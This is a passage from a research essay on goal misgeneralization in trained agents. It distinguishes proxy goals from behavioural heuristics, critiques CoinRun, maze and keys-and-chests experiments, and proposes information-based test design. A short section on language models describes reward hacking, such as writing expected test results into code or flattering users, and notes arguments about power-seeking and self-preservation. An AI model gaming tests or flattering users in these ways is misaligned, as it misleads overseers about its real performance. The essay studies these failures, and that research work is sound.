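# Experiments that separate learned proxy goals from behavioural heuristics

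## Two explanations of the same behaviour

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays capable in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the outcome its designers rewarded. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent can no longer act effectively. Most known examples involve small agents in video games and grid worlds, but some involve language models.

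The term suggests that the agent has a goal, but the wrong one. Another explanation is that the agent has no goal in any useful sense, only rules of action that looked like the pursuit of a goal while the environment stayed as it was in training. Both explanations can fit every recorded action, but they lead to very different predictions about what the agent will do next. Telling them apart requires experiments designed for that purpose.

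### A small example

Take a video-game level that consists of a strip of twenty squares, with gaps and crates along the way. The agent starts at the left. A coin lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the level ends when the agent touches it. The designers have thousands of such levels, all with different layouts, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. (This is a simplified CoinRun, the game in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the best-known experiment on the subject.)

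The *state* is all the facts about the level at a given moment, including where the agent stands, where the coin is and whether a door will open. The *observation* is the information about the state that the agent receives, which here is the picture on the screen. Two different states can produce the same observation, for example when a door that will open looks the same as one that will not. The *reward* is a number that the designers' program issues after each step. It is a function R(s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the resulting state. In the strip, it is 10 when the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the agent's mapping from what it has observed to what it does.

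Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many attempts so that it collects more reward. The designers usually freeze the policy after training. A frozen policy still gives different actions for different observations, but the mapping from observations to actions no longer changes.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) sets out the standard picture, in which a reward function assigns a number to each possible experience and the agent's goal is to maximise some accumulation of those numbers, typically an expected sum in which later rewards count for less. This describes the problem the designers posed, but the trained policy may not contain anything corresponding to it. People in the field often call reward the agent's goal, which can cause confusion between the two. In the strip, the policy never even receives the reward as an input.

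The *training distribution* is the range of environments, with their frequencies, on which the designers trained the agent. In this case, it consists of many layouts with the coin at the right. The *test distribution* is the range on which the agent is later run, such as the same layouts with the coin in a random place. Doing well on the training distribution does not guarantee doing well on the test distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a policy as a function from inputs (states, or histories of observations) to actions. Two versions of this function with different internal parameters can both score well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which version training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others, and on chance factors such as the random initial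 values of its parameters.

At least four policies earn the full reward of 10 on every training level of the strip. The first goes for the coin, the second goes for the end wall, the third tries to get as far right as it can, and the fourth presses right and jumps when something is in the way. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent mostly ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. This is evidence against the first policy but is consistent with the other three.

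### Goal and heuristic

The *intended goal* is the outcome that the designers rewarded, which here is touching the coin. A *proxy goal* is an outcome that accompanied the intended goal in training and that the agent pursues in its own right, changing its means when circumstances change. A *behavioural heuristic* is a learned rule that maps cues to actions regardless of what those actions bring about. Both definitions depend on what the agent would do in different circumstances, so no amount of training footage can show which one applies.

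Suppose a high wall now blocks the strip at square twelve, and a tunnel runs under it from an entrance in plain view at square nine. An agent whose proxy goal is the right-hand end walks left to the entrance and takes the tunnel. An agent that runs the rule "press right, jump at obstacles" keeps jumping at the wall until time runs out.

The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with two players of tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches for the best move with minimax, an algorithm that assumes the opponent will also play its best. The other looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays optimally, but the table gives moves that lose to almost anyone. On this view, saying that an agent pursues a goal is a prediction about how it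 will behave in circumstances it has not met.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact version, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on the middle one of three squares can choose left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

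Suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four, while the cheese is still as likely to be on the right as before. Choosing right now succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and choosing left with probability 0.70. A mouse that pursues the cheese and knows the ice has changed switches to left. A mouse with the rule "go to the side where the cheese usually is" keeps choosing right. This test separates the two explanations better than moving the cheese would, because a mouse with only a rule for approaching cheese would also follow the cheese to its new place.

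The words "is aware of" matter a good deal. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn about the change from repeated trials, and they conclude that a frozen policy generally doesn't count as an agent under their definition, which seems awkward for the present subject. They compare such a policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. The same applies to a policy and its training process.

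A frozen policy can still have a proxy goal, because the observations it maps to actions can carry new information. If it goes left in response to the positions of a wall and a tunnel, on layouts that training never included, it has changed its means without any change in the mapping. Failure to adapt is evidence against a goal only where the agent had the information it needed and was able to act on it. If someone swaps the left and right buttons, and the policy acts on a single picture with no memory of earlier ones, nothing it receives could reveal the swap, so it will run the wrong way whatever it pursues.

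Abel and Ho draw the distinction in much the same way. A runner who wants to avoid injury and then learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch without being separately trained to do so. They call this capacity of goals to combine with new knowledge "perhaps the hallmark" of goal-directed behaviour, although they do not offer it as a necessary and sufficient condition.

The distinction disappears if we say that the rule-follower also has a goal, namely pressing right. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* aims to exclude such cases (its own example is picking actions that start with the letter A) but acknowledges that it has no theory of how to do so. In experiments, we can exclude most such cases by requiring the candidate goal to be a condition of the world that the agent could bring about in more than one way. Being at the right-hand end meets this requirement, but having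 pressed right does not, because there is only one means to it and the agent therefore has no other means to switch to.

### Cases in between

"Press right, jump at obstacles" is a *directional rule*, about as far from a goal as a competent policy can get. After training on thousands of layouts, a policy that follows this rule will clear gaps and dodge enemies on levels it has never met. Skilled behaviour in a new environment, which rules out a capability failure, therefore does not rule out a heuristic.

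A *cue-triggered routine* is harder to recognise. Suppose an agent has learned to approach the end wall whenever it sees it. If the wall is moved to the left or the middle, the agent goes there instead, which looks very much like wanting to reach the wall. The difference shows only when the agent must first take a few steps away from the wall to reach it, because the routine doesn't include those steps.

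An agent can also act on *cached predictions*. During training, it can store an estimate of the reward that tends to follow each action in each kind of situation. "Jump right" at the last gap has a high estimate because reward used to follow it. Only the past consequences of the action shape the behaviour. If the end of the level is walled off, the estimate stays high until the agent has failed often enough to revise it, and a frozen agent never revises it. In the changed level, the caching agent therefore acts at first like one following a heuristic, but its behaviour may improve if its designers let it keep learning.

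The *planner* is at the far end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned part that represents the current state, another that predicts the next state from a state and an action, and a third that predicts reward. At every step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and refines its candidates. If such an agent faced the wall and the tunnel, it would give low scores to sequences that run into the wall, provided that it predicted the effects of walls accurately. A single network without separate parts might do something equivalent implicitly, and researchers have found signs of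 planning inside some such networks.

An agent that doesn't plan can also have a proxy goal as defined above, because the definition requires only that the agent change its means, whatever mechanism produces the change. A large enough collection of rules could include one for tunnels and another for ladders. The distinction between proxy goals and heuristics therefore depends partly on how many kinds of change the agent finds new means for, including kinds for which training could not have prepared a rule.

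Some agents do not fit anywhere on this line because their behaviour switches. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on mazes that always had the cheese in the top-right corner region. In new mazes, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, and tried to predict where the network would go from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the square where the paths diverge to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

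Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context selects among them. They may be right, but straight-line distance to the cheese still predicted the choice after they controlled for the number of steps. Straight-line distance ignores the walls of the maze, so this result fits an agent that reacts to cheese nearby on the screen better than one that considers how far it has to travel. Mini and colleagues say that visual proximity activates the pursuit, and a routine triggered by that cue would produce the same pattern as readily as a goal that the context switches on.

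The same system can also both pursue a goal flexibly and react to cues. The language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its goal in every run of that task. But objects that resembled goals and served no purpose also influenced its behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model had learned associations, such as between keys and progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions did not always suppress them.

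### What controls the behaviour, and how

An agent that goes wrong raises two questions. The first, about *content*, is which feature of the environment is the *controlling feature*, meaning that changing it changes what the agent does. The second, about *form*, is whether the agent pursues that feature as an outcome or only reacts to it.

An experiment can identify content quite precisely without settling form. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* notes in its footnotes that "go to the end of the level" and "always travel to the right" match throughout training, but might lead to different behaviour if the agent didn't start at the left edge or the end weren't on the right. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and the agent continued right through it all 114 times it got there. So the content is "rightwards", rather than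 the coin or the wall. But an agent that tries to get as far right as possible and an agent that presses right would both do this. They would behave differently when faced with the wall and the tunnel, whereas the permeable wall lets both walk straight on.

Scoring an agent by its proxy leaves the same ambiguity. For levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calculates how much reward trained policies would have earned if the designers had rewarded the proxy. It takes the results to suggest that the policies remain capable of pursuing the proxy goal. But a policy following a rule that happens to lead to the proxy would earn the same score.

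The published usage is still not mistaken. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and they say explicitly that the model need not represent the goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. That definition identifies a real kind of failure, but because it covers both proxy goals and heuristics, we cannot use it to choose between them.

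*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that one can always add another condition to the description of a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it may or may not still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well some formal model fits the system.

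No finite set of tests will single out one description of what an agent pursues, but an experiment needs only two candidate descriptions, named in advance, and a situation in which they would lead to different actions. Whether the agent took the tunnel doesn't depend on the observer's interpretation. Researchers must still judge which changes to try, and how many successes it takes before "pursues the right-hand end" is a better summary than a long list of rules.

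### Why prediction depends on the answer

An agent with a proxy goal will look for new means when the old ones stop working, whereas a heuristic either breaks down or keeps producing the same behaviour. A wall is therefore enough to keep an agent that follows a heuristic away from the right-hand end of the strip. If the agent has a proxy goal of reaching that end, anyone trying to stop it also has to consider tunnels, ladders and whatever else it might be able to use.

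Improved ability also affects the two cases differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a planner whose reward model is systematically off. Better predictions would make the planner less clumsy, but could make the misgeneralization worse, because it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The directional rule makes no predictions, so it has none to improve. Heuristics can still be unsafe, because a machine that follows a rule regardless of the consequences can walk off a ledge, and will do so more reliably than an agent that takes account of where it will end up.

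In language models, the current example is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by means its designers did not intend. The post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes a model that coherently seeks reward from a "kludge", a collection of separate proxies, such as writing expected test results into the code or flattering the user, that are tuned to the training tasks. The two can behave identically in training. When scaled up, a competent reward-seeker has reason to use creative new ways of getting reward as they become available, whereas the kludge is unlikely to use strategies unlike any in its training. Arguments that advanced AI systems would seek power assume that those systems pursue goals, because resources and self-preservation matter to an agent only as means to some outcome.

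## Why the published experiments leave the question open

In most experiments on goal misgeneralization, researchers train an agent in environments where the thing they reward always appears with something else, then separate the two and see which one the agent follows. This works well for finding which feature controls the agent's behaviour. It can also provide evidence about whether the agent pursues that feature as a goal, but how much depends mainly on how hard the proxy was to reach.

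### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent is a feedforward network that receives one image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. In test levels with the coin placed at a random reachable spot, the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent with the goal of reaching the end and an agent following the rule "press right, jump at obstacles" would both produce this result, because the test levels are otherwise built like the training levels. The variety of levels does rule out the crude explanation that the agent replays a few memorised sequences of key presses.

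Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Randomising it in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of them) made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomisation helped further. The original agent might simply have failed to recognise a coin in an unusual place, but the 2% result shows that the same kind of network can learn to see such a coin and get to it. The result doesn't show what the improved agent learned, which could be a goal of reaching the coin or the rule "move towards a coin if one is on the screen, otherwise go right".

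Another measurement suggests that the original agent does not ignore the coin completely, although it usually runs past it. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path, so Langosco and colleagues computed how often a policy would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Their agent missed it less often than that, even when training had always put the coin at the end. The coin's influence could come from a weak goal that is usually outweighed by a stronger one, or from a reflex that makes the agent hop at coins close to its path.

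Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no such attraction to the coin. Their agent earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, over 1,000 episodes and ten training runs. The two results are not directly comparable, because Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and they measured reward, whereas Langosco and colleagues counted misses. Still, if two versions of the best-known experiment disagree on whether the coin has any influence, we should be careful about attributing a goal to "the CoinRun agent".

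Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might explain the behaviour, such as navigating towards a tall wall that faces left, and that it is enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists. Their test with a permeable end wall later gave evidence against that alternative. They also say that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself runs an optimisation process towards some objective. CoinRun meets their definition of goal misgeneralization whether or not the agent has a goal in the sense used here.

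Their formal definition is more demanding because it requires goal-directed policies to explain the agent's path better than unoptimised ones do. However, they applied this test only to paths they had constructed themselves in a small grid world, not to the CoinRun agent.

### Finding a way through a maze

The rule "press right" does well in CoinRun because the levels run from left to right. Such a simple rule does less well in mazes. In Langosco and colleagues' Maze I experiment, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

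The closest equivalent of the CoinRun rule would be "go up or right whenever you can". This rule fails because the maze generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which joins squares without ever closing a loop. Exactly one route therefore connects any two squares, and it often leads left or down for a while. A mouse that follows the rule goes up and right until it reaches a dead end, and then pushes against the wall. The picture doesn't change, so a network without memory gives the same action probabilities however long the mouse has been stuck. The mouse might escape by chance, since those probabilities still allow other moves, but it would soon be drawn back.

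A mouse that regularly reaches the corner of mazes it has never seen must choose its steps by the layout of the walls, including walls some distance away. It changes its means when circumstances change, as the definition of a proxy goal requires. The CoinRun agent never had to do this. Maze I is therefore stronger evidence of goal pursuit than CoinRun, although the two experiments look similar and usually appear together as examples of the same thing.

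Maze I excludes the directional rule but leaves open how far the mouse's flexibility extends. The corner was the destination in every training maze, and the test mazes come from the same generator. Over 200 million steps, a network could learn which moves suit which patterns of walls for this one destination, for instance by recognising dead ends and taking whatever corridor is left. Such a network would cope with any new maze of the same kind but might fail at a locked door or a one-way passage, and the experiment includes neither.

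It would also help to know how direct the mouse's routes are, which could be measured by comparing their lengths with those of the shortest routes. In a maze without loops, a mouse that always keeps the wall on the same side will eventually visit every square, including the corner, without knowing where the corner is. A network without memory could hardly follow this rule, though, unless the picture showed which way the mouse had last moved.

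Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at varying positions during training, within an upper-right region whose size they varied from 1 to 16. With larger regions, the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it could be anywhere in the maze. But the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese. Shah and colleagues found CoinRun much easier to correct, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level generalised to coins anywhere.

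Both findings concern which feature controls behaviour, and show how much variety it takes to weaken one feature's control and strengthen another's. The mouse's gradual change in behaviour is equally consistent with two goals changing in strength and with two cues competing for control of its next move.

Maze II removes position from the picture. Here the mouse trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and reaching the line gave the reward. In the test it could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get to the gem). If the mouse had no preference, we would expect something near 50%, so colour clearly matters more to it than shape. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the objects differently, with a yellow diamond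 in training and a red diamond and a yellow line in the test, but colour wins in that description too.)

Maze II is usually cited for this preference, but its route-finding may be more interesting, because the destination was different in every maze. A mouse that only moved towards the yellow patch on the screen would run into walls as often as one that only moved up and right. To reach the gem, the mouse has to find a route from an arbitrary starting square to an arbitrary target, and sometimes move away from the target first. In this respect Maze II is at least as good evidence of pursuit as Maze I. Its weakness is that the mouse had already practised finding routes to something yellow in training. The shift changed the target's shape and added a second object, but it didn't make the target harder to reach.

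A newer experiment applies the method of Maze II on a much larger scale. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in 8 × 8 mazes, some with a second round of training on another object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 episodes per pair.

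Brown and Young then checked whether each agent's choices were coherent. If every object has a score, the probability of choosing A over B should be σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, if A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

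This is a real finding, since nothing in the training required agents to rank objects they had never encountered together. A coherent ranking could reflect goals, as it resembles what economists call rational preferences, but a network in which each colour and shape has a fixed influence on the next move would also produce one. The scores would then measure the strength of those influences. Brown and Young's predictive model is partly inspired by theories of associative learning in animals, which describe how strongly a cue becomes linked to a reward. The model could describe an agent's values or the strength of its cues equally well.

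Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas the mouse in Maze II preferred colour. So even which feature controls behaviour depends on details such as the choice of objects and network. They also found that features rewarded in the first round of training kept some influence after the second, even when it no longer rewarded them. This persistence could come from either an old goal or an old habit.

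### Proxies that were useful in training

In CoinRun and Maze I, the proxy was only a place where the reward happened to be. Other experiments use proxies that helped the agent get its reward. This adds a third possible explanation, that the agent still has the intended goal but is wrong about how to achieve it.

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest gives a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it went after the keys displayed in its inventory.

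Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". An agent with this goal would collect the surplus keys, but so would an agent with the rule "go to a key if there is one within reach", and so might an agent whose goal is to open chests. Keys were so scarce in training that every key could open a chest, and the agent may still be acting on a prediction learned there that picking up a key leads to reward. The detours alone would only slightly reduce such an agent's discounted reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the experiment, a chest opened twenty steps later is worth about 98% as much.

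We can exclude an agent that wants chests, counts the chests on the screen and plans accordingly, because it would stop collecting keys once it had enough. This is evidence against competent pursuit of the intended goal, but it doesn't show that the agent is pursuing keys.

One of the grid worlds in Shah and colleagues' paper has the same structure, with shields in place of keys. The agent moves on a 14 × 14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gets +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it has a shield when it collides, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are very useful, and then ran it for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters well before the 200 steps are over, after which a shield has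 no use.

The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps stopped seeking shields once the monsters were gone, and picked them up about as often as an agent moving at random.

The first agent's behaviour fits both a proxy goal of having shields and a rule of stepping onto nearby shields. The grid world's limit of ten shields per agent might separate the two. The agent observes how many shields it is carrying, and it cannot lose any once no monsters are left. From then on, an agent that wants to have shields has no reason to collect more after the tenth, while one that reacts to the sight of a shield has no reason to stop. Shah and colleagues counted shields over the whole episode, which does not distinguish the two explanations, but counting them separately before and after the agent reaches the limit might.

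The agent's behaviour was also only partly wrong. Shah and colleagues place it between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present, which makes it hard to say at what point the agent has lost the intended goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes a related gap in the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, which requires a misgeneralizing agent to get low reward but doesn't formally define how low.

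The most striking example in Shah and colleagues' paper is an existing agent that wasn't built to demonstrate failure. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit five coloured spheres in an order it isn't given. During training, a partner often visits the spheres in the correct order and may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

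Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that it was going wrong. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is simply a capability failure.

They describe the misgeneralized goal as imitating the demonstration. The agent's good navigation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the partner also has to get around the obstacles, and an agent that stays close behind can avoid them without finding its own route. The rule "move to where the partner just was" would therefore look like skilled pursuit of a goal as long as there is a partner to follow. As with the keys, the agent may also be pursuing the correct order and treating the partner as infallible,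 since the partner was never wrong in training.

Shah and colleagues also tested a language model, Gopher, on arithmetic. They instructed Gopher to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables, and showed it ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When given expressions without unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask a redundant question, such as what 6 is, before answering. Shah and colleagues call its misgeneralized goal "to query the user at least once before giving an answer". A heuristic is the more natural explanation here, because all ten examples begin with a question and copying this pattern is enough to produce the behaviour.

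Their behavioural definition allows this, and in an appendix they apply it to image classifiers. One of these, trained by other researchers on pictures of wolves in snow, labels an animal a wolf if there is snow in the picture and a husky if there isn't. Shah and colleagues say this can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal to detect snow. But the classifier only assigns labels. It has no outcome to bring about and no means that it could vary, so in the terms used here it can only have a heuristic.

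### Measuring return on the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* improves on the earlier experiments by specifying each proxy as its own reward function and scoring the trained agents on it.

The paper divides levels into two kinds, using the true reward R and a proxy reward R̃. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal under R̃ is also optimal under R. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal under R̃ has an expected return under R that is more than a chosen amount C below the optimum. Both definitions compare two reward functions, and neither involves heuristics.

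The paper explains why ordinary training can fail. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels. A policy that performs perfectly on all the other levels and earns nothing on these loses at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with such a policy. For instance, if α is 1% and ε is 2%, the designers would see a loss of at most 0.01. The paper uses this to prove that training can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy after deployment. But the argument depends only on returns, so it applies equally to a heuristic that performs perfectly on the non-distinguishing levels.

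The experiments use three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the third is a version of Keys and Chests. Standard training on a fixed mixture of levels produced misgeneralization in the first and third worlds until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, while about 1% was enough to prevent it in the second. The paper also tests methods that concentrate training on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. These methods were mostly more robust, and in the first world they all prevented misgeneralization when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing.

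Low reward on the distinguishing levels could also mean that the agents had become incompetent there. To check this, the researchers measured a proxy return, which they never used for training. Agents scored +1 for first reaching the corner or for collecting the dish, and in the third grid world the score was the average number of keys held. Where the return on the true goal was low, the proxy return was high, and the agents performed well on almost all the non-distinguishing levels. This is good evidence against a general capability failure.

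It is much weaker evidence for a proxy goal, most clearly in the corner task. The maze generator for this task places a wall on each square with a probability of 25% instead of using Kruskal's algorithm, so the grid is fairly open. An agent could follow the rule "go up or left, whichever is free". On a square away from the edges, walls block both moves with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or one time in sixteen. The rule does worse along the top edge, where only left is useful and a wall blocks it one time in four. It would therefore reach the corner on some levels and get stuck on others. Despite the similar name and picture, the corner task is much weaker evidence of route-finding than Maze I.

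The return is also a weak measure of route quality, so a clumsy rule that eventually reaches the corner scores nearly as well as an agent that takes the shortest path. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, an agent that reaches the corner in ten steps gets a return of 0.999⁹, or about 0.99, and one that wanders for a hundred steps before reaching it gets 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.91.

The dish presents a different difficulty because it is so prominent in the agent's input. Its position appears in six layers, while the cheese's appears in only one. The researchers did this deliberately, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish and so produce a clearer case of misgeneralization. A high dish return confirms that the agent uses the dish, but the dish could be either a goal or a trigger for a heuristic.

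### What the designs have in common

In all of these experiments, the shift changes how the proxy relates to the reward but not how the agent can reach the proxy. Langosco and colleagues move the coin or the cheese, or change the ratio of keys to chests, and Shah and colleagues let the monsters run out or give the agent a bad partner. The end of the level is still to the right, and the agent can still pick up a key by walking over it. None of the shifts blocks the old way to the proxy while leaving another open, as the wall and the tunnel did in the strip. The mazes come closest, because each new layout requires a different route, but training had prepared the agents for new layouts.

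The researchers also tend to settle on a description of the goal after seeing the behaviour. One of Shah and colleagues' criteria for a good example is that they can attribute a goal to the model in the new setting, meaning a non-trivial task that it performs nearly as well as possible. Someone can find such a task for almost any competent behaviour. "Collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests" would fit both an agent that visits most of the chests and one that visits very few. This criticism applies less to Maze I and to Keys and Chests, which implement other people's earlier proposals, made with a particular proxy in mind. It hardly applies to the minimax-regret experiments, where the proxy is a formula, or to Brown and Young, who predict choices they had held back. But even when researchers name the proxy in advance, they also need to name a competing heuristic beforehand.

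None of these experiments includes such a heuristic as a matched control, although one would often be easy to write. For CoinRun, it could be a short program that presses right and jumps when there is an obstacle ahead. For the open grid, it could be the rule "up or left", and for the sphere task, a bot that walks to wherever the partner was a second ago. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they computed how often a policy that can't see the coin would miss it, and the comparison showed that the coin had some influence on their agent. That was a control for content, and the same approach would work for form. If the "up or left" program earned as much proxy return as the trained mouse, the mouse's return would be no reason to credit it with a goal. If the program earned much less, that would exclude the rule, and anyone who still preferred a heuristic would have to propose a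 better one and run it on the same levels.

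## Choosing tests on which the hypotheses disagree

A short program that presses right and jumps at obstacles is useful well before the trained agent plays a test level. Researchers who have written every rival hypothesis as a program can run all the programs on thousands of candidate levels and keep the levels where they act differently. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Write each hypothesis as a policy, detailed enough to give a probability to every action in every level under consideration.
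2. Search for levels in which these policies act differently.
3. Rank those levels by how much information the agent's choice should give about which hypothesis is right.
4. Write down the predictions, and what will count as each outcome, before the agent plays any of the chosen levels.
5. Run the agent.
6. Update the probability of each hypothesis and rank the remaining levels again, since a level that separates two hypotheses is of no use once one of them is out of the running.

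Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, describe a similar workflow for experiments on people. They also test the chosen design on simulated participants, to check that the analysis can recover the model that produced the data. For trained agents, the scripted policies can serve as the simulated participants. If the analysis can't distinguish the "press right" program from its rivals on the chosen levels, it can't classify the trained agent either. Valentin and colleagues mention a case in cognitive science where researchers ran many experiments before anyone recognised that the competing models were indistinguishable under certain conditions.

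### How much a test can reveal

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a hypothesis gives action a the probability p(a), the entropy of its prediction is H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), in bits. A certain action has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The information we can expect from a level is

expected information = H(Σ wᵢpᵢ) − Σ wᵢH(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the prediction of hypothesis i and wᵢ is the current probability of that hypothesis. In words, it is the entropy of the averaged action prediction minus the average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction.

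We want to know how much a test should reduce our uncertainty about the hypotheses. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, show that the formula gives this quantity. On average, learning the action reduces our uncertainty about the hypothesis by as much as learning the hypothesis would reduce our uncertainty about the action, and the second reduction is usually much easier to calculate. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls this expected reduction the most popular criterion for telling models apart and refers to work by Box and Hill from as early as 1967.

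Three equally likely hypotheses might each predict with certainty which of three possible actions an agent will take on a level. On an ordinary training level, all three predict the same action, so the averaged prediction is also certain and the level gives 0 bits of information about which hypothesis is correct. If one hypothesis predicts a different action from the other two, the averaged prediction puts 2/3 on one action and 1/3 on another, and the level gives 0.92 bits. If all three predict different actions, the level gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify the correct hypothesis from a single action.

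Real agents act less predictably. Suppose that under each hypothesis the agent takes the predicted action 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time. Each prediction now has an entropy of 0.569 bits, which we subtract from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The ordinary level still gives 0 bits. When one hypothesis predicts a different action from the other two, the averaged prediction is 61.7%, 33.3% and 5%, and the level gives 1.175 − 0.569 = 0.61 bits. When all three predictions differ, it gives 1.585 − 0.569 = 1.02 bits. So 10% noise removes about a third of the information, and a single action can no longer rule out a hypothesis with certainty. If the agent takes an action that only one hypothesis predicts, the probability of that hypothesis rises from a third to 90%.

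Subtracting the average entropy also keeps us from choosing levels just because the outcome is hard to predict. At a fork where both routes are equally good under every hypothesis, the agent's choice is unpredictable but gives 0 bits of information about which hypothesis is right. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a criterion based only on unpredictability can keep selecting such cases.

Ties between equally short routes can also weaken a test that seems to separate the hypotheses. Suppose a mouse wants either the cheese or the corner, and the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner. A mouse that wants the cheese always collects it, and one that wants the corner collects it half the time. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the level gives 0.31 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if the cheese were well away from both routes. *Mitigating Goal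 Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would still class this level as distinguishing, because its definition requires only that *some* ideal corner-seeker misses the cheese. The paper calls such levels "possibly" distinguishing for this reason.

### Information about the right thing

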